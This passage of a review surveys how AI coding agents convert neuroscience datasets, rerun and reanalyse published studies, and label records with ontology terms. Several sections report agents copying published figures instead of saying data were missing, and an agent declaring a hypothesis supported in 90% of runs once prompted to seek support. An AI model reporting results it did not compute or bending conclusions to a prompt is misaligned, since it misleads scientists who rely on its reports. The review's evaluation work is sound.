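| Microscope image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
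|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True movement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Recorded by the camera | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Gap filled at frame 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Nine values stretched to ten | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

In the last row, only the first and last values are right. Image 4 has a value of 4.7, so it is paired with movement from about two-thirds of a frame later. The error is largest just after the gap and shrinks towards the end. A single lost frame can shift the data by at most one frame, or about 33 milliseconds. But if the camera lost five frames in a row near the start of a long session, the movement values just after the gap would be almost five frames out, or about 165 milliseconds.

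This error could reverse the answer in a study of whether neurons fire before or after a movement. The stretched data place movements that follow the gap too early, so a neuron that fired shortly before a movement might seem to be responding to it. The error makes no difference to a study of whether mice move more when they are older.

One of the two runs with stretched data passed every outcome metric and is among the 11 full passes in the first round. Its decoder accuracy was 29% above the reference, which would reassure anyone who looked only at that number. Three of the four correctly aligned runs were more than 50% above the reference, and the fourth had no comparable result. The stretching may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but the runs could also have differed in other ways.

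The Chen data posed a similar problem. Software had tracked the height of the mouse's tongue in a video and given each measurement a confidence score between 0 and 1. When the tongue was out of sight, the score dropped and the measured height was mostly noise. The tracker also occasionally jumped to another feature for a moment. The agent had to classify the height in each 50-millisecond interval as low, middle or high.

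Two Codex runs replaced the low-confidence measurements with the session's average and also corrected the sudden jumps. Two Claude Code runs dealt only with the low-confidence measurements, an approach Zhang and Branson considered acceptable. The third Claude Code run set the confidence threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.9 and used the nearest single measurement instead of an average. The third Codex run did no cleaning and used the last raw measurement in each window, so a hidden tongue could count as high or low more or less at random.

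This time the decoder detected the worst case. Its accuracy on tongue position was about 30% below the reference for the run with no cleaning and above the reference for the other five, including the one with the loose threshold. A decoder can detect errors that fill the data with noise, but it is much worse at detecting consistent errors.

### Assuming what the data mean

Labels can be reversed and still be perfectly consistent. The choice codes used by the International Brain Laboratory (IBL) are easy to reverse because +1 means left. Even the word "left" is slightly confusing. The laboratory's *IBL behavioral data* (2021) describes how the mice turn a wheel to move a striped pattern from one side of a screen to the middle, so a mouse responding to a pattern on the left has to move it to the right.

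All three Codex runs found the convention in the source code of the consortium's software library and labelled the choices correctly. All three Claude Code runs assumed that −1 meant left and reversed every label. In one of these, the agent added a comment beside the relevant line of code stating that −1 was left. A reviewer who read the comment without checking the library would probably have found it reassuring.

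The Claude Code runs predicted choice 7 to 9% less accurately than the reference. Swapping the choice labels doesn't affect accuracy, so the neurons that Claude Code should have filtered out are a more likely cause. Someone who investigated the low score might well have fixed the filter, seen the accuracy rise and concluded that the labels were correct.

The consequences depend on what the scientist does next. *Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain* reports that midbrain neurons became active before the mouse chose the side opposite theirs, and quieter before it chose their own side. A scientist looking for the same pattern in the reversed data would find the opposite, and might report that the finding had failed to replicate. Forebrain neurons in that study could prefer either side, so a reversal would be harder to notice in their data.

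An agent could have discovered the error in about a minute, without reading any documentation, by comparing the mouse's choices with the side the pattern was on. A trained mouse gets most of the easy trials right, so the two should usually agree. With reversed labels, the mouse would seem to choose the wrong side almost every time.

### Trusting a field's name

Zhang and Branson treat misleading names as a special case of false assumptions. In the Hasnain licking dataset, the fields called R and L hold the side the mouse was told to lick. To label the side it actually licked, an agent had to use other fields.

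Four of the six runs, two from each agent, copied R directly as the direction of the lick. The other two got it right in different ways. One Claude Code run combined the instruction with the result, so that a lick was to the right if the mouse had been told right and succeeded, or had been told left and failed. One Codex run used the recorded times of the licks and took the first one after the signal to respond. (It was also the Codex run that converted only 12 of the 44 sessions.)

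Suppose a mouse completes 200 trials and licks the wrong side on 40 of them. Copying R gives the right label for 160 trials, or 80%, and the wrong label for the other 40. That accuracy would be tolerable for some purposes, but scientists often rely on the mistakes to separate what an animal was told from what it did. A neuron that tracks the instruction and one that tracks the movement behave differently only on the 40 failures, because the instruction and the movement match on every other trial. In the faulty dataset, the "lick direction" always equals the instruction, so a neuron that tracked the instruction would look like one that controlled the tongue.

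All four faulty runs predicted their own version of the lick direction 4 to 7% more accurately than the reference predicted the real one. An automatic comparison of the labels with the recorded lick times would have caught the problem, but an agent would think to write one only if it already suspected that the name was misleading.

### What the agents could have checked

These errors were mostly silent, and they concerned what the measurements meant and what a scientist would want to do with them. A programmer who knew no neuroscience could review the code for stretching the movement data and find nothing wrong, because the code does exactly what it was written to do.

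In most of the examples, the agent also had the information it needed. The README file explained the dropped frames, the library's code defined the choices, and the lick times were in the same data structure as R and L. Zhang and Branson had the impression, which they did not measure, that agents paid close attention to detail but were less likely than an experienced researcher to check an assumption against several sources. This is striking because the prompt devoted a step to comparing the code, the data and the paper.

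That account fits some categories of error better than others. An agent that misreads a field needs to look up what the field means. But the Codex runs that filtered the Zhong data had read the paper and followed it too literally. They could not have learned from any document that the filters were unsuitable for a new purpose; they needed to think about who would use the dataset. The agent that averaged over 750 milliseconds presumably knew how long each picture lasted, since its window was exactly that length plus the grey period. More checking would not obviously have helped it either.

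Zhang and Branson suggest that laboratories could prevent these errors by releasing working code that goes from the raw files to the finished variables, giving fields clear names, including the processed variables that most people will want, and stating how many sessions, trials and neurons to expect. If the Hasnain field had been called "instructed right", probably none of the six runs would have misread it. A movement trace with the gaps already filled would have made the stretching unnecessary.

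Good documentation isn't always enough. Each recording from the Allen Institute's slower microscope covers up to eight depths of the brain at once, and the institute stores each depth in its own file. It calls each file an "experiment" and the whole recording a "session", and gives each its own identification number. The right step was to combine all the files from each session, but all six runs treated each file as a separate session.

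All six agents had described the distinction in their worksheets, and they had also seen the institute's tutorial code. One Codex run read both identification numbers into its program but then grouped the data by the wrong one. Zhang and Branson attribute the error partly to the names, because the two terms mean the same thing in many other datasets. A reviewer who read only the worksheets would have correctly concluded that the agents understood the data, but would have missed the mistake in the code.

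Splitting the sessions makes some studies impossible, such as testing whether neurons at different depths tend to fire together, which requires knowing that they were recorded at the same time. It also duplicates data, so the same mouse's running speed appears up to eight times. A statistical test that treated the copies as independent recordings would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

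In five of the six runs, the splitting could not be seen from the number of sessions, which was about 15% lower than the reference. Those runs had also left out some of the recordings, with about 30% of the neurons, and this removed more sessions than the splitting added. Only the sixth, a Codex run that kept nearly the right number of neurons, had noticeably more sessions than the reference.

### Errors that vary and errors that recur

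The agents did not always repeat their mistakes from one run to the next. For each of the seven decisions, the table shows how many of each agent's three runs Zhang and Branson faulted.

| Decision | Dataset | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons to keep | Zhong | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Time resolution | Allen | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Dropped camera frames | Majnik | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
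| Cleaning the tongue measurements | Chen | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Meaning of +1 and −1 | IBL | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Direction of the lick | Hasnain | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Grouping files into sessions | Allen | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the whole benchmark, each agent's grades varied between runs on more than 20% of the 206 questions. About ten of those went from *match* to *incorrect*, as with the direction of the lick. According to Zhang and Branson, most errors varied between runs, and agents got only a few questions wrong every time.

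The 20% is based on grades, so it misses some real differences between runs and includes some trivial ones. Codex received the same grade for its first two runs on the Zhong data, though it kept different neurons in each. A change from *ok* to *match* counts as a difference but usually has no practical effect.

Errors that vary between runs probably have more to do with carelessness or chance than with ability. Claude Code could work out the direction of a lick, because it did so once, but it didn't do so reliably. With an error like this, a second run has a fair chance of giving a different answer. The disagreement shows the scientist where to look, but not which answer is right. A majority vote of the six runs would have chosen the wrong lick direction by four to two.

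When an agent makes the same mistake in every run, repeating the work only creates false confidence. Someone who ran Claude Code three times on the IBL data would have seen all three runs agree that −1 meant left. Comparing them with Codex's runs would have shown that the two agents disagreed. No comparison among these six runs would have exposed the error in the Allen sessions, so a person or program would have needed an independent source of the right answer to catch it.

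Three runs are too few to show that an error always recurs. An agent that makes a mistake 80% of the time would make it in all three runs about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> is 0.51), and a scientist could easily conclude that the agent always makes it. Even the error that occurred in all six runs on the Allen data could be one that agents avoid in one run out of ten, since such an error would appear in all six runs about half the time (0.9<sup>6</sup> is 0.53).

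An error can also change from one type to the other when the model changes. On the Hasnain data, one of GPT-5.4's three runs converted only 12 sessions, and comparing the runs would have exposed the mistake. Comparing GPT-5.6's three runs would not have helped, because all three made the same mistake. One of the Opus 5 runs also made it.

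## Rerunning and reanalysing published studies

The strongest evidence for full autonomy comes from rerunning published analyses with their original data and code, which is an easier job than data conversion. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called SocSci-Repro-Bench. Claude Code completed 93% of the benchmark's tasks correctly with no human help. Agents do less well when they have to write the analysis themselves.

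### Rerunning the original code

SocSci-Repro-Bench has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Before writing the tasks, the researchers ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time, so a wrong answer is almost certainly the agent's mistake. Ten tasks are impossible because the necessary data are missing, and the correct answer to those is "No Data".

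A typical task asked for one coefficient from a regression table, or for the item with the highest value in a figure. The agent had to get the archived code running and read the answer from the output. It had no web access and no copy of the paper. The researchers had also removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details from the files, so that the agent couldn't recall the published result.

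Claude Code used Opus 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.3-Codex. The figures are averages over three runs.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks left unanswered because of an error the agent couldn't fix | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks correctly identified | 100% | 100% |

Memory probably doesn't explain these results. When the researchers asked the agents to guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year, Claude Code got all four right for 11% of the papers and Codex for none. Both agents also did about as well on papers published after their training data ended.

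Even here, small error rates add up across a paper's tasks. Claude Code got 93.4% of tasks right, and the papers have about four tasks each. If errors were independent, it would get about 76% of papers entirely right (0.934<sup>4.1</sup>). The actual figure was 78%, so about 12 of the 54 papers had at least one wrong answer.

Codex often couldn't get the code to run. Some scripts contained file paths from the author's own computer, such as a Dropbox folder on drive D. Others needed the commercial program Stata, or used a Python function that newer versions have dropped. Claude Code solved every problem of this kind. Codex had extra instructions for dealing with them, and without those it completed only 47% of the tasks. About a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong.

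Claude Code and Codex did much better than earlier agents on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark for rerunning published studies. The best agent in 2024 scored 19% on the hardest level, and later tests with newer models reached 51%. Alizadeh and colleagues tried Claude Code and Codex on the benchmark's 28 social science papers, and both scored 100%. After the researchers removed identifying details, the scores fell to 89% and 77%. The older scores also cover other fields, so the comparison is rough, but the progress is clear. The drop also suggests that any benchmark with recognisable papers will overstate the agents' abilities.

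### Results that nobody can reproduce

An agent that works alone has to recognise when a task is impossible. One of the 54 papers studied cheating on surveys in Germany and the United States, but its archive has only the German data. The right answers are 0.236 for the share of Germans who cheated and "No Data" for the Americans. Both agents got all ten of the impossible tasks right in every run, though this was easier because the questions included an instruction to write "No Data" if data were missing.

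The researchers then repeated the test with the original paper in the folder. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. On the impossible tasks, accuracy fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to take the published number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. A scientist couldn't catch this by checking the answer against the paper, because the numbers would match.

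In a third version, the prompt also told the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was then 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the prompt, which seems right for Codex. But Claude Code had done no better with the paper and an ordinary prompt, so in its case the paper itself was probably the problem. (Ten tasks and three runs make only 30 answers per agent, so the gap between 63% and 70% is two answers.)

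### Why rerunning is easier than converting

The original code already contains nearly every decision that an agent would have to make in a conversion. In the IBL's data, for example, +1 means left. A study's original script for those data already treats +1 that way, so an agent that runs the script gets it right without knowing the convention. The remaining work is mostly software repair, where mistakes tend to be obvious because a missing package or a wrong path stops the program with an error message.

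A person can also compare a rerun's result with the published number in seconds, whereas a new conversion has no published correct version to check against. Full autonomy is therefore less risky for reruns, as long as the agent hasn't seen the published number. But a match shows only that the agent did what the authors did, which could include a mistake such as confusing left and right.

### Taking the code away

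Without the code, an agent has to write a new program from the paper's description, which Kasieczka, Nachman and Wamorkar (2026) call a translation task. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured how much difference this makes. They gave agents varying amounts of information about a 2014 study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and asked them to reproduce 72 of its coefficients. The agents were Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. A coefficient counted as an exact match if its effect size, test statistic and significance marker were the same as in the original study.

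| Information supplied | Exact match, Claude Code | Exact match, Codex | Same sign and significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods only | under 1% | 1.1% | 69% (Claude Code), 78% (Codex) |
| "Model + Results", without the code | under 1% | 39.4% | over 91% for both |
| The same, with the code | 100% | 100% | over 91% for both |

(The paper apparently misprinted one significance marker, which no agent could reproduce.)

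The missed matches that the researchers inspected came mainly from four choices that the authors' code settled but neither the paper nor its supplement mentions. For example, the survey recorded an income of 999,996 for people who didn't answer the question, and an agent had to notice this and decide how to treat those people. Different choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. Agents face the same kind of choice when they convert a dataset. Many of the agents' choices were defensible, so an inexact match often isn't an error.

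*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger set of 48 papers from economics and political science. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but neither the code nor the results. In early versions that included the results, agents often copied them. For the three best agents, 85 to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as in the paper. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones, which is a small difference by statistical standards. A wrong sign in about one coefficient in ten is still too many for most purposes, although some of those coefficients were probably close to zero.

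Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the errors to incomplete descriptions in the papers and fewer to the agents. An AI agent diagnosed the errors by comparing the two sets of code, so the exact split is uncertain, but the overall finding fits what happened in the immigration study.

In machine learning, the success rate also falls when agents are given less of the original material. The best agent in *RECLAIM* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% when it had to train the models itself, and 12% when there was no code. Stronger models existed at the time, so the decline is more informative than the percentages themselves.

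### Eye patients at Moorfields

Medical researchers often have data and a question but no existing code. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude on records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The records cover 7,802 eyes (the abstract says patients) with a form of macular degeneration that doctors treat with repeated injections. An earlier paper had analysed the same records, and its results and code, which the agent did not receive, served as the reference.

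All 27 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus. In nine, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the study's aims, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan from the researchers. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 finished.

All nine of the agent's own plans were broadly sound, with the right statistical methods and the main types of variable, though some were vague about details that later mattered. But a good plan didn't guarantee good code. The most detailed plan excluded the number of injections from the statistical model, but the agent's code included it. In the run with the vaguest plan, the agent selected exactly the right eyes.

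The simplest results were almost exactly right. For example, the median time for an eye to reach good vision (70 letters on a chart) was 2.03 or 2.04 years in the completed runs. Anyone who checked only those figures would have approved every completed run.

The errors were in which eyes the agent included and how it built the model. The reference analysis of that outcome used 5,978 eyes. Seven of the nine runs with the agent's own plan, each in a separate session, used 5,794 because the code excluded cases that fell exactly on a cutoff. In another test, the language model produced the published figure of 5,978 when the researchers asked for it, but it hadn't used that figure to correct its own count.

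The detailed plan mostly fixed this error, and seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. But in all eight, the agent included the number of injections in the model, even though the plan had an instruction to leave it out and gave the reason.

The consequences show up in the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly groups reach an outcome. In the reference, the ratio is 1.434 for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start, which means that an eye that started five letters ahead was 43% more likely to reach good vision at any given moment. Four of the eight runs agreed with the reference to within 1%. The other four had ratios of 1.22 to 1.26, which roughly halves the apparent advantage.

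By this measure, the runs with less guidance did better. Seven of the nine runs with the agent's own plan produced the right hazard ratio, although five of them reported it as 1.075 per letter, which is equivalent to 1.436 per five letters. The samples are small, but the detailed plan seems to have fixed one mistake and made another more likely.

Wu and colleagues judged that two runs contained clinically meaningful errors. In one, the agent concluded that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach good vision, where the reference showed no difference between drugs. In the other, it concluded that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for less time, and called this paradoxical. A clinician would probably question the second conclusion, but the first is plausible enough to go unnoticed.

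The run with the paradoxical finding had split the records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This error raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks eyes by outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867, just as faulty data had raised the decoders' scores in the mouse benchmark.

The published analysis used as the reference had faults too, so an agent that matched it perfectly would have repeated them. The analysis didn't account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, and the data violated one of its model's assumptions. None of the agent's original runs tested that assumption. When the researchers later asked for such checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

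### Seven stages from video to result

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include Branson from the mouse benchmark, gave agents a much longer task in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. The agents had to work out from videos which of ten genetic lines of fruit flies walked differently from a control group. Scientists had used light to control particular neurons in the flies.

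A full analysis has seven stages. The agent first has to track each fly, put the tracks into common coordinates, locate 21 points on each body, and calculate features of the movement. It then has to identify when the flies are walking, work out when each leg is on the ground, and run the statistical tests. One stage might take a scientist from hours to months.

The researchers first tested each stage separately, using Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in different harnesses. Nearly every run passed the stages for calculating features and identifying walking. No run passed the fly-tracking stage, and only two of 12 passed the leg-movement stage. With correct inputs, Opus also passed the statistical testing stage every time.

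None of the 12 runs that attempted the whole analysis got the final result right. Together, they found one of the 48 effects they should have found. The agents received full instructions for every stage in six of these runs and only the scientific goal in the other six, but the instructions didn't improve the final result.

To test whether bad tracking at the start caused the failures, Horstmann and colleagues replaced it with correct tracking in the six runs with full instructions. All six still failed. When the researchers supplied correct inputs from every earlier stage, Claude Code passed the final stage in two of three runs and Codex in one of three. Most of the problems therefore arose in the middle stages.

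The agents also did worse on individual stages when these were part of the long job, even where earlier errors couldn't affect the score. Most agents could locate the body points when that was the only task, but in the long job, only one of the six runs with full instructions did. Some agents trained their models for less time than before. Nearly half of the model files for body points and walking were in the wrong format, though the prompt specified the right one.

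Agents improved their work most reliably when they had a score to aim for. For the body points, they had labelled examples and could measure their own error. Every run that made more than one attempt improved, and nine of 11 submitted their best version. For tracking, they had no correct answers to compare with, so they had to judge quality themselves. Six of eight runs submitted something worse than an earlier attempt, and four submitted something worse than their first. Agents often looked at images of the results but missed errors that a person would have seen, such as markers beside the flies instead of on them.

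Data conversion usually offers no score for correctness either, so agents may have the same difficulty there.

### Archived particle collisions

Particle physicists have tried letting agents carry out whole studies on old data. The H1 experiment in Germany recorded collisions between protons and electrons or positrons from 1992 to 2007. According to *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (2026), the H1 collaboration has kept the simulations, software, calibrations and documentation as well as the data. An agent working on H1 data therefore has far more to consult than one working from a typical downloaded dataset.

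In a July talk, *Agent-Assisted Data Analysis*, Klest (2026) reported using teams of agents since early May to run five analyses in parallel, three of which were already under review by the collaboration. An analysis usually takes about two years of work to reach that review, and Klest estimated about a month with agents. After about an hour of back and forth with Klest, the agents also got simulation software from the early 1990s working, though even its remaining experts find it troublesome.

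Klest said that agents can "kind of" do a whole H1 analysis, but that this "currently needs constant supervision". Poorly documented parts of the analysis caused the biggest problems. To check the work, Klest suggests treating agents like students, by asking them to reproduce known results and make diagnostic plots, and having other agents criticise the code. The talk is good evidence that an expert can work much faster with agents, but Klest didn't report how many errors the agents made, and the three analyses had not yet passed the collaboration's review.

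In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for autonomy. Their agents analysed public data from the ALEPH, DELPHI and CMS experiments. Given only a short description of the goal and general guidance on methods, the agents planned the analysis, estimated the uncertainties and wrote a report. Other agents reviewed each phase. A person stepped in at one point, to approve looking at the final data. By contrast, in *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), physicists guided agents through a measurement on ALEPH data.

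One of the autonomous results was a type of measurement that nobody had made with such data before, so the agents can't have copied a published answer. But Moreno and colleagues describe their results as single-run demonstrations, so there is no success rate to compare with the other studies. On a cursory review, they found the reports typically indistinguishable from a junior graduate student's, but such a review would miss most of the silent errors in the Moorfields study. They also say experts must thoroughly check the output before it counts as a scientific result. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an agent that reconstructed a published measurement and then investigated an open question. It does not claim that an agent can certify a complete analysis either.

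### How far the amount of help explains the results

The table puts the studies roughly in order of how much of the answer the agents received.

| Study | What the agents received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues, 54 papers | Data and working code | Every task correct for 78% of papers (Claude Code) or 36% (Codex) |
| Kohler and colleagues | Data and a description of the methods | 85–91% of coefficients with the right sign (three best agents) |
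| Wu and colleagues, detailed plan | Data and a full analysis plan | Right number of eyes in 7 of 8 completed runs, right hazard ratio in 4 |
| Wu and colleagues, aims only | Data and definitions of the outcomes | Right number of eyes in 2 of 9 runs, right hazard ratio in 7 |
| Horstmann and colleagues, whole analysis | Raw data, with or without instructions for each stage | Right final result in 0 of 12 runs |

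The pattern in the table fits the idea that agents do better when they receive more of the answer. But the studies used different models, fields and standards, so the table can't establish that. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, and they show that the kind of help matters more than the amount.

Working code helps agents most. In the immigration study, it raised Claude Code's exact matches from under 1% to 100% with the same data and model. Correct intermediate data also helped in the fly study. Written instructions fixed the number of eyes in the Moorfields study but not the statistical model, and they made no difference to the final result in the fly study. Published results are the riskiest kind of help, because an agent can copy them.

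The length of a job also affects whether agents succeed. In the fly study, agents given the whole job failed at stages they had passed when given those stages alone, even with the same instructions. It may be safer to give an agent one stage at a time and check the result before starting the next.

Reinterpreting data, unlike rerunning an analysis, ends with someone deciding what the numbers mean. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this step in the immigration study by asking each agent to investigate the question afresh 20 times. The agents' estimates were broadly in line with those of human research teams that had analysed the same data. The researchers then told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%.

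Human researchers also draw inconsistent conclusions from their results. Across 73 teams, the share of each team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. But one sentence in the prompt can change an agent's conclusion, and a reviewer who checked only the estimates would not notice.

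## Labelling, mapping and standardising data records

Before a scientist can pool data from many studies, someone has to describe the records in the same terms. If one laboratory writes "BJ cells" in a free-text note and another writes a catalogue number, a search for one will miss records that use the other. The usual remedy is an ontology, a controlled vocabulary in which each term has an identifier and links to broader and narrower terms. A curator reads the note, finds the matching term and attaches its identifier to the record. Pooling surveys takes similar judgement, because two research groups rarely ask a question in the same words.

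Language models can save curators a lot of this work, and on one task agents have performed within the range of trained people. But some of the highest accuracy figures come from studies that counted a label as correct if a person accepted it, or that left out the hardest cases.

Many of the systems that label, map and standardise records are not agents. Some call a language model once to read a record and return a label. Others are fixed workflows, in which a program calls the model at set points. The model can't choose to open another file or test a guess. An agent can, so it might avoid some of these systems' errors.

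### Annotating experiments in the Gemma database

Gemma is a database of experiments on gene activity. Trained undergraduate assistants label each experiment with ontology terms, and a second curator checks some of the labels. In *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on more than 9,000 of these experiments. The model had to identify the mouse strain in 6,013 experiments and the cell line in 3,377. It read each experiment's description in the public archive and, for just over half of the experiments, parts of the published article.

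The full list of 156 strain terms fitted in the prompt, so labelling strains took a single call to GPT-4o, which labelled 77% of these experiments correctly. The cell line vocabulary has 46,032 terms, too many for one prompt, so the researchers used a fixed workflow with two calls. GPT-4o first picked out the names of cell lines in the text. Software then retrieved the 50 most similar terms for each name, and GPT-4o chose one. It labelled 59% of the cell line experiments correctly.

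The curators had made mistakes too. Where GPT-4o disagreed with them, they rechecked the sources, and they corrected their own labels in 247 experiments, 230 of them for strains. In one case, the archive gave the strain as FVB, and the curators had missed the more exact FVB/N in the article.

For strains, this check found curator errors in about 4% of experiments and GPT-4o errors in 23%. The comparison favours the curators because nobody rechecked the experiments where they and GPT-4o agreed, and both could have been wrong. Rogic and colleagues also didn't measure how often two curators agree.

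### Finding the right term and choosing it

The cell line workflow could fail at several points. In one experiment, GPT-4o mistook "NoCa", the scientists' label for patients with no cancer, for a cell line. In another, it correctly picked out "BJ cells", but the software ranked the right term 87th by similarity, so the term wasn't among the 50 candidates and GPT-4o chose "BJ-derived cell line" instead.

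A model can also choose the wrong term when the right one is on the list. One description mentioned mouse mesenchymal stem cells, and the general term for them ranked 13th on the list, but GPT-4o chose RCB1991, a specific cell line that nothing in the text supported.

A better model might have avoided the first and last of these mistakes, but no model could have picked the BJ term, because it wasn't on the list of candidates. A longer list would have fixed that case, though Rogic and colleagues tried up to 200 candidates on a sample of experiments and found little overall benefit. An agent could have searched again with different wording.

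GPT-4o also tended to be too specific, for example returning the substrain C57BL/6J when the record supported only C57BL/6. These errors fell significantly, but didn't disappear, with one added sentence in the prompt telling the model to prefer the more general term unless the text named the substrain.

GPT-4o had to support each label with a quotation from the source, which makes some errors easy to spot. For example, when it returned FVB/NJ for an experiment that mentioned only FVB, the quotation contained only FVB. Across four models, more than 98% of quotations matched the source, ignoring punctuation and spacing. But quotations can't help a curator spot missing labels, and in 484 of the 1,377 strain experiments that GPT-4o got wrong, its only error was leaving strains out.

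### Newer models and agents with tools

On samples of 500 experiments, Rogic and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4o and two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The newer models may be somewhat better than their scores, because the existing labels are imperfect. When a curator reviewed 156 of the newer cell line labels, 71 turned out to be correct. (The 156 weren't a representative sample.)

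Tools can make a larger difference. Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent*, describe ARMS, an agent that standardises old records from an atlas of human tissue. ARMS can look up the rules for each field and search the ontologies. On 839 records, 93% of the values it entered matched an expert's, and it reproduced 85% of the expert's values. The same model without these tools scored 56% and 51%.

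These scores partly reflect values that recur in many records. For fields that require an ontology term, ARMS reproduced 80% of the expert's values, but only 67% when each distinct value counted once. However, ARMS also lost marks for following its instructions to leave fields blank where the expert had kept old sample identifiers that broke the template's rules. Excluding fields with such conflicts raised its overall scores to 95% and 89%.

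In two-thirds of its distinct disagreements with the expert, ARMS left the value blank, compared with 19% for the model without tools. Blanks are safer than wrong values because a reviewer can see that something is missing. Only 29 of ARMS's 461 disagreements involved an entry that differed in content from the expert's value and appeared nowhere in the original record.

The best evidence for autonomy in labelling comes from comparative anatomy. In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, Balhoff and Lapp (2026) had Claude Code and Codex translate descriptions of animals' bodies into ontology terms. For a curved tooth crown, for example, the agent had to find one term for the crown and another for its shape. It could consult the original article, four ontologies and the guide that human curators had used for the same task in an earlier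 study, and it could check its output with a script.

Agents using five models scored within the range of three trained curators on nearly every measure. The three Claude models outperformed two of the curators on most of the four measures, but the best curator was clearly ahead on two. Balhoff and Lapp put the cost of the two Opus models at $0.26 and $0.43 per anatomical feature, compared with $7.41 to $54.35 for a person. Two smaller models that ran on a laptop produced nonexistent identifiers or stopped partway, and neither completed a full run.

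The human curators differed considerably, so their range was an easy standard to meet. The scoring also gives partial credit for related terms, so the averages don't show how many labels a person would have to correct. The reference answers had been public since 2018, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, unlike the mouse benchmark, this study gave people and agents the same task, and the agents performed well.

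### Labels that authors accepted

In *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers*, Watter, Engel and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed workflow on articles from German research centres. Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked for datasets that the articles' authors had deposited in public repositories. It then read each dataset's web page and filled in a form with details such as the organism and tissue. The researchers sent the completed forms to those authors, who could accept, edit or delete each entry and add missing ones.

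The workflow found deposits for 31 articles, and the authors of 17 replied, which gave 39 datasets. They accepted 513 entries, deleted nine and added 57. Averaged across datasets, precision was 99.65% and recall was 93.75%. (Pooling all the entries gives 98.3% and 90.0%.)

Watter and colleagues warn that a suggestion can be wrong even when the dataset's authors, who know the data best, accept it. The authors saw the suggestions before forming their own view, so they may have let plausible mistakes stand, as reviewers of AI output do in other settings. A missing entry counted against the workflow only if an author noticed it and added it, and an author who accepted the whole form without reading it would have given the workflow a perfect score.

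The researchers therefore made a second, deliberately strict estimate. They ran six current models on ten datasets that had expert labels made independently of the workflow, and counted every difference from those labels as an error, even a near-synonym or a slightly broader term. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 53.0% and 66.5%, compared with 96.17% in the researchers' own review.

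Watter and colleagues conclude that the true figure lies in between. A reviewer would have almost nothing to do if it is near the top of the range, but a large share of the labels would need attention if it is near the bottom. The models were also somewhat inconsistent. When the researchers repeated a run on identical inputs, the share of labels common to both runs averaged 78% to 91%, depending on the model.

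### Matching one survey's questions to another's

Survey questions can look equivalent but differ in an important detail. One survey asks whether "you or other adults in your household" ever skipped meals for lack of money, and another asks only about "you". Someone who never skipped meals but lives with a parent who did could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

Kim, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Semiautomated Data Harmonization Pipeline*, used GPT-4o to match questions from eight projects to a common set of 154. The projects belong to a consortium that studies chronic disease in the United States. In this workflow, researchers reviewed and corrected each batch of matches before moving on. Of 884 survey items, 812 had a match at the end. Average accuracy was 86.7% before review and 95.9% after, and the model cost $11.44 to run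 for all eight projects.

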